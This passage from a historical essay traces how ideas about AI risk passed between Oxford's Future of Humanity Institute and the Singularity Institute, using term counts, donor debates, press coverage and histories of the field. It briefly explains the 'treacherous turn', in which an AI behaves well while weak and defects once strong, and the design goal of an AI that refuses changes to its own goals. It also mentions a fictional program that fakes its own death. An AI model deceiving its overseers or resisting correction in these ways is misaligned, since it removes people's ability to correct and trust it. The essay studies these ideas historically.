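The counts below cover only the main texts, not reference lists or readers' comments. "X-risk" counts as existential risk, and "anthropic bias" and "observation selection effects" count as anthropic reasoning. Each citation that names Bostrom counts once, including repeat citations of the same work. The last column counts other works by Armstrong or Sandberg, including one cited as "Armstrong et al." that Bostrom co-wrote.

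| Text | Existential risk | Differential technological development | Anthropic reasoning | Singleton | Citations of Bostrom | Other FHI citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement of charitable status, 2001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax-form missions, 2000–2013 (four versions) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Summary of AI risks, 2010 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Tallinn–Evans appeal, 2010 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
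| Summer appeal, 2011 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strategic plan, 2011 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *So You Want to Save the World*, 2011 | 25 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 3 |

"Astronomical waste", "information hazard" and "unilateralist's curse" do not appear in any of these texts. The absence of "unilateralist's curse" is unsurprising, since the idea was only beginning to circulate in 2012.

The texts differ greatly in length and purpose, so the totals do not measure belief. A short appeal has little room for philosophy, and its writer may avoid unfamiliar words. But length does not explain the zeros for the 2010 summary, which was long enough to discuss evolution, Gödel machines and John Rawls's moral philosophy. Its authors knew Bostrom's work and chose to write about "catastrophic risks".

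### The technical programme

The institute's main technical problems came from its own attempt to design a mind that could safely rewrite itself. In the 2010 summary, Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrated the goal with the example of Gandhi, who does not want to kill people and would therefore refuse a pill that would make him want to. Similarly, an AI that could predict the effects of changing its own code should normally refuse changes that would alter its goals. They wanted researchers to find a design that had this property and started with good goals, since a separate "conscience" would only restrain an AI that wanted something else.

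Many of the difficulties on Muehlhauser's list are of this kind. For example, an AI may have a goal defined in terms of its current picture of the world, and then discover that the picture is wrong. It would need a way to decide what the old goal means in the new picture. Another difficulty is the "5-and-10 problem", which a commenter on his post explained. An agent that always takes the larger sum must choose between $5 and $10. It reasons that if it chose the $5, then $5 would have to be more than $10, because it always takes the larger sum. It therefore takes the $5. It makes this mistake because it uses facts about its own behaviour to decide how to behave.

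FHI staff did contribute to this list, partly by proposing an alternative to Friendly AI. Armstrong and his colleagues had studied "Oracle AI", a confined system that would only answer questions. In *What are your most important disagreements with other FHI/SIAI people*, an FHI researcher doubted that anyone could build a Friendly AI in time and wanted to explore several other routes, including an Oracle. The researcher was more worried about AI than colleagues in Oxford were, and about as worried as people at the Singularity Institute. Since an FHI researcher who shared the institute's fears still disagreed with its focus on Friendly AI, it would be strange to credit Oxford with that focus.

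### Training people in rationality

The institute's other large project was teaching people to think more clearly. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, in April 2003 Yudkowsky hoped to write a book on rationality that would attract the "extremely bright programmers" the institute needed. He had this idea more than three years before Overcoming Bias opened, so it cannot have come from FHI's support for that blog, though that support did bring him readers.

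By 2011 the project involved much more than recruiting programmers. Notes on a conversation with GiveWell, published by Open Philanthropy (2011), describe Yudkowsky's plan to turn his online essays into two books. They also describe a proposed panel of experts that would sort out the evidence on popular but poorly understood subjects such as nutrition. The panel would help the public and show that skill at "making sense of the world" exists.

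Muehlhauser justified rationality training partly as a way to help supporters of x-risk reduction avoid common errors in thinking, using an Oxford term to explain a project that had begun for other reasons. The training also brought in money. Several larger donors first came across the institute through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel Yudkowsky published online in instalments from 2010.

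Not all supporters accepted the institute's account of this work. When its summer 2011 appeal described a Rationality Minicamp as "wildly successful", a commenter complained that the only evidence was the institute's word and a few participants' reports, and asked how anyone would know if the camp had failed. The strategic plan proposed handing the training to a separate organisation so the institute could focus on Friendly AI. A commenter on *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011) asked why it would not do the same with the Singularity Summit. The training group became the Center for Applied Rationality in 2012, and the institute sold the Summit that December.

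### Donors and doubters

Some LessWrong members responded generously to the appeals. One emptied a bank account to give $2,700 in December 2010, and did so again to give $5,100 the following summer. Another wrote a cheque for $13,200. Early in the first appeal, a donor estimated that people commenting on the forum had given about $6,700 of the $8,500 raised by then. This suggests that the institute at first raised money mainly from readers who already knew its arguments.

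Commenters then debated whether it was rational to give away all one's savings. One argued that anyone who thought it a good idea to give the institute $10,000 must already believe that this would do much more good than saving a child's life, so it would be odd for that person to refuse because of the risk of eviction. Others replied that a donor ruined by one gift could not make larger gifts later. The commenters did not need a theory of existential risk to make these arguments, but they compared the institute with other charities much as Salamon had in 2009.

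In August 2010 Ian Turner, commenting on a blog post by GiveWell (2010), asked what would happen if a charity trying to reduce existential risk "ended up bringing about the end of life". The objection applied especially to the Singularity Institute, because its mission was still to develop a self-improving AI.

Some readers were not convinced that an intelligence explosion would happen. A commenter on the end-of-year fundraiser post suspected that evolution, through long trial and error, had given humans a method of prediction that no intelligence could improve without slow and extensive experiments. Appeals to the value of the long-term future do not address this doubt about whether the danger exists.

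### Other existential risks

*Other Existential Risks* (2010), a LessWrong post by someone who accepted the category of existential risk, made the most careful criticism of the institute's use of it. The post argued that the importance of preventing existential disaster gave no special reason to work on AI. It cited FHI's own 2008 conference, where speakers had discussed many kinds of global catastrophe, including several unrelated to future technology.

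The author thought the institute was relying on two further claims: that researching AI and encouraging rational thought were the best ways for an organisation with its resources to prevent existential disaster, and that donating to the institute was the most cost-effective way for anyone to reduce existential risk. To support the first claim, the institute would have to compare work on AI with work on other dangers, and the author knew of no detailed comparison it had made.

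A little algebra shows why Bostrom's large numbers cannot settle the matter. Let V be the value of humanity's future if it survives. Suppose that a dollar given to an AI charity reduces the probability of extinction by a, and that a dollar given to a biosecurity charity reduces it by b. The donations are worth

a × V and b × V,

so the first is a ÷ b times as good as the second. V cancels out. Astronomical waste may be a reason to prefer either charity to one that relieves present suffering, but it does not help a donor to choose between them.

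The post considered five reasons for putting AI first:

| Reason to put AI first | The author's reply |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI will probably arrive within a century, perhaps much sooner | This would settle the matter if true, but nobody at the institute had justified the timing in detail |
| A Friendly AI would protect people from the other dangers | It might arrive too late to help with them |
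| Humanity will need a Friendly AI eventually | Working on it now could take effort away from nearer dangers |
| Advanced technologies receive too little attention | So do all existential risks, and people may neglect a problem because they can do nothing about it |
| Nuclear war and shortages of resources would leave survivors | They could still end humanity's chance of a much better future |

The last reply used Oxford's ideas to argue against the institute's supporters. Its author cited astronomical waste to argue that anything that permanently prevented a "transhuman paradise" was an existential risk, even if people survived it. This is very close to Bostrom's definition. Supporters who took existential risk to mean only extinction could dismiss nuclear war more easily than they could have under his definition.

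The author also argued that its members' cleverness was a poor reason to trust the institute, since brilliance in one subject is weak evidence of good judgement about how to save the world. For example, Alexander Grothendieck, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, left his research institute in 1970 and campaigned for the survival of humanity with little political skill or success.

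Shulman replied in the comments that people work on several other existential risks because the same dangers come in smaller forms. For example, governments prepare for engineered diseases because one might kill many thousands of people, and this work also gives some protection against a disease that could kill everyone. AI had no comparable smaller disaster attracting much attention, though concern about military drones was beginning to produce some interest in machine ethics. He noted that the time left until 2100 was considerably longer than the whole history of AI research, and he expected cheaper computers and better brain imaging to help researchers.

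These are the kinds of argument the institute needed, because they bear on a and b. They make AI look more neglected and more urgent than the post had allowed, but Shulman did not quantify the comparison or show that the Singularity Institute was the right place to send the money, which was the second claim. The following year, Muehlhauser listed the comparison between AI and other existential risks as an open problem, although he began the same text by stating that machine superintelligence would determine the planet's future this century. In February 2014, *Other Existential Risks* gained a note from its author saying that the organisation had changed so much since 2010 that the criticisms no longer applied to it.

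## How histories of AI safety credit Oxford

Journalists, critics and former colleagues disagree about who started AI safety. Popular accounts usually begin with Yudkowsky, while FHI's former staff and the reporters who covered its closure begin with Bostrom. Hardly any of these writers tried to measure what one institute took from the other, so their accounts are better evidence of the two men's reputations than of their influence.

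### Yudkowsky as founder

The New York Times published *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, a profile of Yudkowsky, on 12 September 2025, four days before he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The profile introduces him as the founder of MIRI and as a man who has spent two decades warning against powerful AI. This introduction omits Brian and Sabine Atkins, and the early years when the institute was trying to build a superintelligence itself. The biography that booksellers print with his work more modestly calls him a co-founder of MIRI and "a founding researcher" of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

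One profile can supply the wording for many later articles. The Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted the profile as *DoomsdAI*, with an introduction that presents Yudkowsky as a central figure in the history of artificial intelligence as a whole. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, repeated the profile's phrase "prophet of doom" when it reviewed the book. All three articles therefore mostly reflect one newspaper's judgement.

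Critics of AI safety also put Yudkowsky at its centre. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run a company that aims to automate work, complained that the movement had no standard argument they could answer. They wrote that Yudkowsky was its central figure and that his new book came closest to a canonical case. Bostrom had made a book-length case in *Superintelligence* eleven years earlier. Duncan's essay *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026) has chapters on "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles", and none of its eleven headings mentions Bostrom or Oxford. Gyges (2026), in the cruder *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, treats everyone outside Yudkowsky's circle as a smokescreen for it, which implies that Oxford could have contributed little except respectability.

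These writers mostly want to know who speaks for AI safety now, and Yudkowsky is a reasonable answer, but his fame in 2026 is not evidence of who influenced whom in 2001. In an anniversary post named after the book, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) call the book an instant bestseller and list admirers as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. A congressman held up the book in the chamber in January 2026.

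### FHI's closure

Most accounts that centre on Oxford date from 2024 or later, when FHI had just closed and its former staff were looking back on it. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak before the pandemic. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed the institute on 16 April 2024.

FHI's staff blamed the university's bureaucracy. Sandberg recalls that it took 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. He also admits that FHI put too little effort into its relations with the faculty. Other former staff were harsher about FHI's management. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that being uncooperative had constantly done FHI serious harm, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, criticised Bostrom's management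 in a resignation letter in August 2021.

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that Émile Torres, a former supporter of longtermism (the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority), was about to publish an email Bostrom had sent to the Extropians list in 1996. In it, Bostrom said he thought black people were less intelligent than white people, and he used a racial slur. He published the email himself first, with an apology. The university suspended him, and in August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. According to Bostrom, the university later gave lack of administrative capacity as its reason for closing FHI and said the email had played no part.

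Ough tells this story at length from interviews with former staff. When those people wrote about FHI's achievements, they had just lost the institute and its reputation had suffered badly, which matters for judging what they wrote.

### What FHI's retrospectives claim

On his website, Bostrom writes that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) "helped incubate" the field of AI safety research, the existential risk and rationalist communities, and effective altruism. According to FHI's closing page, the institute was "involved in the germination" of a similar list of ideas. Both phrases allow for contributions by others. For the rationalists, "helped incubate" seems fair if it means supporting the blog from which LessWrong grew, but too strong if it means that Oxford gave Yudkowsky the idea of teaching rationality, which he had in 2003.

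Sandberg's list of concepts "originally invented at FHI" gives Oxford the most credit. Besides the ideas that Bostrom published before FHI opened, it includes exploratory engineering, Drexler's practice of designing machines that nobody can yet build. Sandberg writes that Drexler pioneered the practice at FHI, but Drexler joined in 2011, and Bostrom had already described it in his 1997 essay. The list also includes whole brain emulation, although Hanson was writing about the economics of emulated brains in 1994. FHI did a great deal to develop both subjects after they had begun elsewhere.

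Elsewhere Sandberg makes a more modest and believable claim. He concedes that on many topics FHI was not the only early actor, and that outside associates often did "the lion's share" of building the field. In his view, one of FHI's main roles was to give these people a stable place to visit and talk. Such help leaves few citations, so a history based on published papers would probably miss it.

Ough's two accounts differ in emphasis. The subtitle of his magazine article credits Oxford's FHI with bringing us the concept of existential risk, but Ough writes in the text that Bostrom was studying such risks by 2001, four years before FHI existed. In the book, Ough calls FHI the parent of rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, then allows that "midwife" might be a better word. He thinks that without FHI, people would still have invented AI governance and considered whether digital minds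 can feel, but would have noticed the dangers of AI later and had less expertise. This view is compatible with most of the ideas having come from elsewhere.

He also includes critics of FHI. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar there, told him that much of its work was of low quality and perhaps harmful. She objected to its habit of sorting existential risks into categories such as AI and disease instead of studying the institutions that produce them. She grants that FHI's research may have had an impact but questions whether its influence was good.

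### How the press covered the closure

Reporters who covered the closure relied heavily on FHI's description of itself. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI 'Existential Risk' Research Shuts Down* says FHI and Bostrom "taught the world to fear existential AI risks", and reproduces the list of ideas from the closing page. It also describes FHI as an organisation focused on the dangers of AI, although in its early years FHI mainly studied human enhancement. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* takes its explanation of the closure from Sandberg's report. These articles therefore add little independent support to FHI's account. They do show a reporter in 2024 giving Bostrom the role that other reporters gave Yudkowsky a year later.

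The Guardian called Bostrom an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher" in a headline. Ough thinks this greatly exaggerated the importance of a single donation.

### Scholars and critics

Historians of existential risk give Bostrom a clearer role, partly because he named the field they write about. Beard and Torres's *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (2020) dates the field from his formal definition of existential risk and divides its later history into three waves: the first openly transhumanist, the second shaped by longtermism and effective altruism, and the third drawing on subjects such as disaster studies and environmental science. A history of attempts to design a safe superintelligence would more naturally start with *Creating Friendly AI*, and much of the disagreement over who came first is about which field's history to write.

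Other scholars start the history much earlier. In *X-Risk* (2020), Thomas Moynihan, a historian who worked with FHI, argues that people discovered during the Enlightenment that humanity could die out. On his account, Bostrom gave a name and a structure to a worry that was already more than two centuries old. Elise Bohan, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the history of transhumanism, also later worked at FHI. A good part of the scholarly history therefore comes from people whom FHI employed or hosted, though these links do not make their work unreliable.

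"Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, focuses less on founders and describes how overlapping communities became one through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. If the field grew this way, it may be more useful to ask what Oxford and the Singularity Institute each supplied than which of them founded it.

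The best-known critical history is "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Torres. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, Extropianism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which Gebru and Torres trace to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that this tradition drives both the race to build general AI and the fear of it. They place both Bostrom and Yudkowsky in the tradition, so they say little about which man influenced the other. Torres also took Bostrom's 1996 email and his apology for it as evidence that eugenics motivated longtermism.

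Gebru and Torres are right that Bostrom and Yudkowsky shared a background, and the Extropians list is good evidence of it. That background is weaker evidence about any particular argument, since Hanson and Yudkowsky came from the same list and disagreed about most of what would follow the first superintelligence. Blaming Bostrom for a movement implies that he had great power over it, so his critics may overstate his influence, as his admirers may when they give him credit.

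### Muehlhauser's histories of 2012

In March 2012, while Muehlhauser was running the Singularity Institute, he posted on LessWrong a narrative of how people became aware of the risks of AI and a timeline of early ideas about those risks.

The narrative has sections on Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom. The section on Yudkowsky, which doubles as a history of the institute, is about three times as long as the one on Bostrom. Muehlhauser apologised for this, explaining that he worked with Yudkowsky. He thought the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, rather than Yudkowsky, had probably done the most to start the discussion.

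Readers objected to the tone of Muehlhauser's history. One laughed aloud at a heading that was just Yudkowsky's name, and warned that outsiders already accused the forum of worshipping him. Another thought the history read like a school textbook about long-dead statesmen. When someone objected to the claim that an institute mailing list hosted some of the "most advanced" decision theory work anywhere, Muehlhauser changed the words to "most interesting". He seems to have made the history somewhat less flattering under pressure from its intended readers.

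Muehlhauser also criticized Yudkowsky's scholarship. He listed 34 works that *Creating Friendly AI* could have cited, from a 1952 paper by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch to several from 2000 and 2001. He then quoted Yudkowsky's January 2006 remark that, as far as he could tell, "there are no existing major works to cite" on his subject. That year, Yudkowsky drafted two chapters for a book Bostrom was editing. Bostrom had by then discussed superintelligence in several papers, so Yudkowsky either did not count these as major works or meant a narrower subject, such as how to design a Friendly AI.

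Muehlhauser, though a careful insider, wrongly says that Bostrom was still at Yale when Bostrom became an adviser to the institute in 2004. Bostrom had moved to Oxford in 2003.

### Old ideas under new names

A reader of the timeline doubted that finding out who had thought of each idea first was worth Muehlhauser's time. He replied that history could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and show how often people reached the same conclusions independently. He makes a similar point in the timeline, where he argues that the ideas passed from person to person over many decades and did not come from a few great men.

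| Year | Source | Muehlhauser's label |
|---|---|---|
| 1863 | Samuel Butler's essay on machines that might replace humans | Existential risk, with a call to give up the technology |
| 1947 | A story by Jack Williamson in which robots protect people until life is unbearable | "Perverse instantiation" |
| 1966 | Maxwell Cade's prediction that rival nations would hand power to machines until one authority ruled the Earth | Convergence towards a singleton |
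| 1977 | A novel by Thomas J. Ryan about a program that fakes its own death | "Treacherous turn" |
| 1988 | Hans Moravec's case for hurrying towards AI despite its dangers | AI as protection against other existential threats |

Most of these labels are Bostrom's, and he had not yet published the book that made "perverse instantiation" and "treacherous turn" well known. Perverse instantiation means satisfying the letter of a goal in a way that whoever set it would hate. In a treacherous turn, an AI that behaved well while it was weak stops doing so once it is strong enough.

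Bostrom and Yudkowsky both argued in 2001 or 2002 that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology because it could help with other dangers, and it is disputed whether one got the idea from the other. Moravec, a roboticist, had made the general argument more than a decade earlier, which makes it less likely that either man needed the other to think of it.

The labels can also make old writers seem closer to Bostrom than they were. Butler feared that machines would displace humans as the dominant beings on Earth, but he had no category that grouped this with plagues or with a contented society that never developed further, as Bostrom's definition does. So the timeline is good evidence that people feared AI before Bostrom, but not that any of them had the concept of existential risk.

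### How Oxford could get too little credit

Missing citations are the most obvious cause. Yudkowsky cited few people, so historians can infer little when he doesn't cite an author. The institute's appeals to donors rarely cited anyone either. But Yudkowsky did quote Bostrom's definition of existential risk in full in 2001.

Authors can also lose credit when their ideas become so well known that people stop citing the source. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". In his timeline, for example, Muehlhauser credits Bostrom with the word "singleton", which was still unusual, but uses "existential risk" in the entry for 1863 without mentioning him. By 2012 a LessWrong reader would have taken the phrase for ordinary English.

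A famous founder may also get credit for other people's work. Merton described this too, calling it the Matthew effect after the Gospel verse about giving more to those who already have. Someone who learns about existential risk from a book by Yudkowsky will probably remember it as his idea. Among academics, Bostrom may get the credit instead, since a professor's journal papers are easier to cite than a self-taught writer's blog posts.

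### How Oxford could get too much credit

*Superintelligence* is the most likely reason for histories to overcount Oxford's contributions. In 2012, while Bostrom was still writing it, Muehlhauser described the book as meant to organise a decade of published and unpublished work by researchers at both institutes, along with new insights. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it in public, and Sam Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. Many readers must have first met the Singularity Institute's arguments in this book by an Oxford professor. For instance, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that AIs with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom cited him, but the idea became known by Bostrom's term, instrumental convergence.

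Histories make similar mistakes about ideas with shared origins. Ough credits Bostrom with the "paperclip maximiser", an AI that turns the Earth into paperclip factories because it has no other goal. Bostrom published the example in 2003, but in March of that year Yudkowsky had written to the Extropians list about a machine intelligence devoted to making endless paperclips. Either man could have taken the image from the other. Ough's endnote for the quotation also cites the wrong source, Bostrom's paper on computer simulations, when the words come from another paper of the same year.

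How much credit Oxford receives also depends on who is counted as part of it. LessWrong's *Future of Humanity Institute* lists Hanson and Ćirković as research associates. Hanson taught economics in Virginia and had proposed the Great Filter in the 1990s, before FHI existed. Crediting FHI with all of its associates' ideas would include many that came from the Extropians list.

### Evidence that would separate the two

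A historian needs evidence that is likely if Oxford influenced the institute and unlikely if it did not. Some invented numbers show why a shared word is not enough. Suppose someone is 50% confident that a certain idea reached the institute from Bostrom. His term has a 90% chance of appearing in the institute's documents if it did, and a 70% chance if it did not, since the staff read the same blogs as everyone else. Finding the term raises the confidence only to

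0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 56%.

Failing to find it would lower the confidence to 25%, a much larger change. So the near-absence of Oxford's terms from the institute's plans and appeals could be more informative than their presence on LessWrong, unless the writers had other reasons to avoid those terms.

Dated drafts would be better evidence of influence. If an argument is missing from a draft that Yudkowsky wrote before he read Bostrom but appears in the next version, the change has few explanations other than Bostrom's influence. If the chance of finding such a change is 50% with influence and 10% without it, finding one would raise confidence in influence from 50% to 83%. The most useful documents would be the spring 2001 drafts of *Creating Friendly AI* and "Existential Risks" and any letters between the two men. Distinctive details also help, such as Yudkowsky's statement of where badly programmed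 superintelligence ranks among the "bangs", which can only have come from Bostrom's list.

The earliest exchanges are the hardest to recover. Muehlhauser ended his timeline in 1993 partly because members of the Extropians list had agreed to keep its early discussions private, and he made public only the posts he could find from 1998 onwards. Wei Dai, who posted a copy that search engines could index, also found posts from 1996 and 1997 in the archive. Bostrom joined the list before then, and most posts from those earlier years remain private. They could contain evidence that an idea now credited to Oxford or the Singularity Institute came from a third person whom neither history mentions.

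Rediscovery matters for judging how much difference Oxford made. If several people reached an idea without reading one another, as Muehlhauser's timeline suggests for the danger of self-improving machines, somebody would probably have brought it to the Singularity Institute without Oxford. An idea that nobody else developed independently, such as a detailed model of the unilateralist's curse, would be a better candidate for something that only Oxford provided. Surveys could also ask people who work on AI safety whether they read Bostrom or Yudkowsky first. The answers would measure each man's influence on later recruits, most of whom arrived long after the institute had settled its views.
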